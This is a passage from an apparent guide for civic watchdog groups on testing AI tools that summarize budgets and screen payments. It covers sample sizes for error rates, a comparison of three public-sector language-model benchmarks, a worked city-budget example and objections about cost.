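Planting problems in a ledger is the most practical way to estimate recall, since nobody knows how many real problems the ledger contains. The group should plant them in a copy, never in the records other people use. It should also plant legitimate entries that look like problems, such as two equal payments for two months of cleaning. The recall estimate will probably still be too high, because people plant problems they can imagine, and a clever fraud may look different.

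Finally, the test needs a human baseline. Volunteers could answer the same questions from the same records, in the time they would normally have. If they get 4% of budget figures wrong, a tool with a 1% error rate is an improvement. The group should also test volunteers as they use the tool, since people who accept its mistakes too readily may do worse than the tool's score suggests.

### How many cases are enough

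Suppose a group checks 300 answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

The group can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. In general, if a group finds no errors in n checks, it can say with the same confidence that the rate is below about 3/n.

| To show an error rate below | Checks needed, with no errors |
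|---|---|
| 5% | about 60 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.3% | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

For 95% of a tool's 20-claim summaries to be fully correct, its error rate needs to be about 0.3% per claim, assuming errors are independent. Proving that level of reliability takes about 1,000 checks without an error, so a demonstration with ten good answers proves very little.

Most tests will find some errors. If a group finds 5 in 500 checks, the observed error rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4% to 2.3%. (This is the Wilson interval; a more conservative method gives a lower bound of 0.3%.) The group can fairly claim that its tool is right at least 97% of the time on such questions, but not that it is 99% accurate.

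These calculations assume that the checks are independent. If 300 claims come from 15 summaries of 20 claims each, one misread definition could cause errors throughout a summary. In the worst case, where the claims in each summary are all right or all wrong, the group has in effect made only 15 checks. Finding no errors would then show only that the error rate is below about 18%. Checking one claim from each of 300 documents is much more informative.

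The calculations are also invalid if the group keeps drawing new samples until one shows no errors, or retests the tool on the same cases after fixing its mistakes.

Detecting a difference between parties takes even larger samples. If a tool wrongly flags 4% of one party's innocent payments and 2% of the other's, a group would need to test about 1,100 innocent payments from each party to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The paired test, which swaps the party labels on the same payments, needs far fewer because only the label changes.

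### What existing benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks test language models for government use. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde et al., 2026) has 22,066 questions and answers on subjects such as benefits and tax, generated from the British government's website, gov.uk. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael et al., 2026), by a team at Bundesdruckerei, the German federal printing company, tests models on German public-sector work. *From Values to Benchmarks* (Samson, Gornishka et al., 2026) presents a Dutch test built for the City of Amsterdam.

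| | CitizenQuery | MÖVE | Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main material | Questions about official guidance | Laws, court decisions and ministry publications | General knowledge, city letters and translated news |
| Models tested | 11 | 39 | More than 30 |
| Do models get the documents? | No | Yes | For summaries and simplification |
| Can it show whether models abstain when they should? | No | No | Yes |
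| Does it cover budget tables or payments? | No | No | No |
| Does it test equal treatment of parties? | No | No | No |

All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how today's tools perform. The studies' designs and the patterns they found are more useful.

The Amsterdam results are the best evidence that abstention needs its own test. Samson and colleagues used language models to generate prompts that a model should answer by admitting a limitation, for instance because the question rests on a false premise or lacks necessary information. They then filtered and corrected the prompts by hand, which left 530. GPT-5 scored highest of any model for factual accuracy (0.76) but lowest for admitting its limits (0.14, compared with 0.43 for the older GPT-4o). A group that chose a model by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the one that scored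 worst at admitting its limits. The researchers had turned the models' reasoning off or down as far as possible, which may have hurt GPT-5's performance.

CitizenQuery found that models abstained less than 2% of the time. This is less worrying than it looks, because gov.uk contained the answer to every question. Average scores ranged from about 0.75 to 0.87 out of 1 when models received no examples. ChatGPT 5.2 had a median of 0.96 but a mean of 0.81, so most of its answers were excellent and a minority were very poor. Someone choosing a tool could not see this from the average alone.

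The CitizenQuery score can also miss an important omission. It combines the share of a model's claims that the reference answer supports with a kind of recall: the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the reference. If the reference has five facts, one of them an important exception, an answer that splits the other four into five supported claims gets a perfect score without mentioning the exception. An audit test should check for each required fact.

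Majithia and colleagues treat gov.uk as the only source of truth, which is a deeper problem for auditing. This makes sense for someone who wants to know how to claim a benefit, but an auditor has to ask whether the official text is right. If tools were tested only against official text, one that repeated the US Medicaid agency's false figure of 5 million New Yorkers would have passed.

MÖVE comes closer to an audit because its models answer from documents. Faithfulness averaged 0.76 on two sets of short passages and 0.54 on legal texts of about 5,500 words. Some of the gap may come from the reference answers, which Dalerci and colleagues had collected from the web and checked only in samples. Still, the gap is a good reason to test a tool on documents of the same length as those people will give it.

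Dalerci and colleagues also checked their own benchmark. They had three model judges score the same outputs on five measures, and the judges reached the usual minimum for acceptable agreement on only one. The top model for answering questions was statistically tied with 15 others. The expert-written sets contain 40 summaries and 72 questions, and a model that answered all 72 questions correctly could still have a true error rate of about 4%. A difference of a few places in the ranking is therefore not a good reason for a group to choose one tool over another.

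MÖVE includes a political test that asked models how 64 German parties had answered policy questions. The best model got 67% of the positions right. This test measures knowledge of the parties, so a model could do well and still judge one party's spending more harshly than another's. The Amsterdam team left political bias out of its first version because its advisers considered it less urgent, but it is one of the most important things to test in a civic audit tool.

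Dalerci and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Rystrøm and colleagues that found no existing benchmark met public-sector requirements. Auditing also involves screening payments and checking official claims, and none of these three benchmarks covers either task. A group can use them to shortlist models but will still need its own test.

The Amsterdam team interviewed 18 city staff about choosing models, and even some technical staff struggled to interpret raw benchmark scores. A list of permitted uses would probably help a watchdog group more than a score of 0.81.

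### From test results to permitted uses: a city budget tool

The website of Civic Brief, an open-source project that summarizes government documents, shows a sample city budget next to a plain-language brief. The brief reports that property tax will rise by 8.2%, that roads will get $4.1 million more and school buildings $2.3 million more, and that the city will delay replacing police vehicles. It also correctly calculates that the owner of a $300,000 home will pay about $270 more a year.

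An expert's answer key would reveal three problems:

- The budget plans to spend $148.2 million and raise $142.8 million. The brief never mentions the $5.4 million gap, which is arguably the most important fact in the document.
- The tax rate rises from 1.12 to 1.21 per $100, which is 8.0%. The budget itself says 8.2%, so the brief is faithful to a mistake.
- The budget attributes the vehicle delay to "Public Safety", which might mean fire engines or ambulances as well as police cars.

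With the weights above, these errors might score 10, 1 and 3. Civic Brief plans to have a second model check each summary against the source. That check could catch the police vehicles, but it would probably pass the tax figure, and it could easily miss the gap because the source supports every sentence about the other items. This is a demonstration on sample data, so it doesn't show how the tool performs on real budgets.

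Now suppose that a group tests a similar tool, with a payment screener added, on its own city's records. The group has decided that a false accusation does nine times as much harm as a true finding does good. The results and the uses they justify might look like this:

| Test | Result | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions about single figures | 5 wrong | Reading aid; publish a figure only after a person opens the cell |
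| 60 budget briefs with 300 material points in the key | 39 points missing, affecting 27 briefs | None until the group fixes the omissions |
| 100 questions with the necessary record removed | 18 invented answers | Block questions about years or departments not in the collection |
| 40 problems planted in a copy of the ledger | 30 found | No all-clears |
| Top 50 flags in the real ledger | 20 real problems | Leads for the auditor |
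| 200 questions asked again with the mayor's party swapped | 2 answers changed, one in each party's favour | No restriction, but keep monitoring |
| 100 questions asked five times each | 6 gave different figures | Ask three times and abstain if the figures differ |

The briefs include 87% of the material points, but 45% of the briefs leave out something important. The easiest fix is a fixed box at the top of every brief showing revenue, spending, the gap between them and the tax change, all calculated by ordinary code. The group would then test the briefs again on new budgets.

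The screener's 40% precision is well above the auditor's 10% threshold, so the top 50 flags are worth sending. It caught 75% of the planted problems, with a 95% interval for recall of about 60% to 86%. It probably misses at least one problem in seven, and possibly two in five, so the group shouldn't use it to declare the city's payments clean.

Publishing the flags takes more work. Suppose a reviewer keeps 19 of the 20 real problems and removes 27 of the 30 false ones. Then

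precision = 19 / (19 + 3) ≈ 86%

which is still below the 90% bar. If the right of reply exposes two of the three remaining mistakes, 19 of 20 findings will be true, or 95%. That seems to clear the bar, but a sample of 20 is so small that the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 99%. The group should therefore publish only the findings for which it has strong evidence in each case, such as an invoice and a contract that the city accepts as genuine. The other findings can go to the auditor as leads.

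A few months later, the provider updates the model. The group reruns the 500 questions and finds 14 errors, including the original five. The error rate is still only 2.8%, but nine new errors and no corrections are unlikely to be due to chance. The group should return to the old version if it can, or tell users about the change and find out what the new errors have in common.

### Two objections

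Strict criteria may favour rich organisations. A national newspaper can hire an accountant to write an answer key, but a tenants' association probably can't. Officials could also misuse the criteria by refusing to read any complaint prepared with a tool that hasn't passed an expensive test.

The time and money needed for testing depend mostly on how the tool is used. A resident with a question about one payment needs to check that payment rather than test the tool. A group that wants to test budget answers would need ten hours for 300 checks at two minutes each. Running the model is cheap. Samson and colleagues estimated that the models they could price cost no more than about $1.55 per thousand prompts. Groups in similar towns could share an answer key and each add some local cases.

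Professional auditing also makes allowances for small offices. GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) makes a separate review of each audit optional and encourages offices to adapt their monitoring to their circumstances. One American county's meeting papers include slides about applying these standards, apparently from a two-person audit office. Because both people worked on every audit, the office had no separate review of each one, but it had an outside peer review every three years. Two small watchdog groups could similarly review each other's work.

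This doesn't fully answer the objection, since testing legal summaries requires answer keys written by experts, and good lawyers are expensive. A poor group may have to limit itself to simple comparisons of payments and contracts. But lowering the standard for its accusations would shift the burden of errors to the people it accuses, who may be no richer. Officials should judge a complaint by its evidence, whether or not the tool behind it has passed a test.

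The other objection is that nobody was reading most of these records before, so an imperfect tool should be compared with no scrutiny at all. This is a strong argument for tools that help people read records or find leads. A brief that covers most of a budget may be much better than a 400-page PDF that a resident never opens, provided she knows the brief is incomplete.

The rule already makes this comparison for published findings, because it weighs publishing against silence. Suppose a group publishes 50 findings, of which 40 are true. If a false finding does as much harm as a true one does good, the total is 40 − 10 = 30, and the town is better off than with no scrutiny. If a false finding does nine times as much harm, the total is 40 − 90 = −50, and the town is worse off.

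The objection is stronger where scrutiny is scarce. In a town with no newspaper or auditor, a true finding may be worth twice as much because nobody else would have made it. If H stays the same, the bar falls from 90% to about 82%. But a false accusation may also do more harm there, because the town has no reporter to correct it. If H also doubles, the bar stays at 90%.
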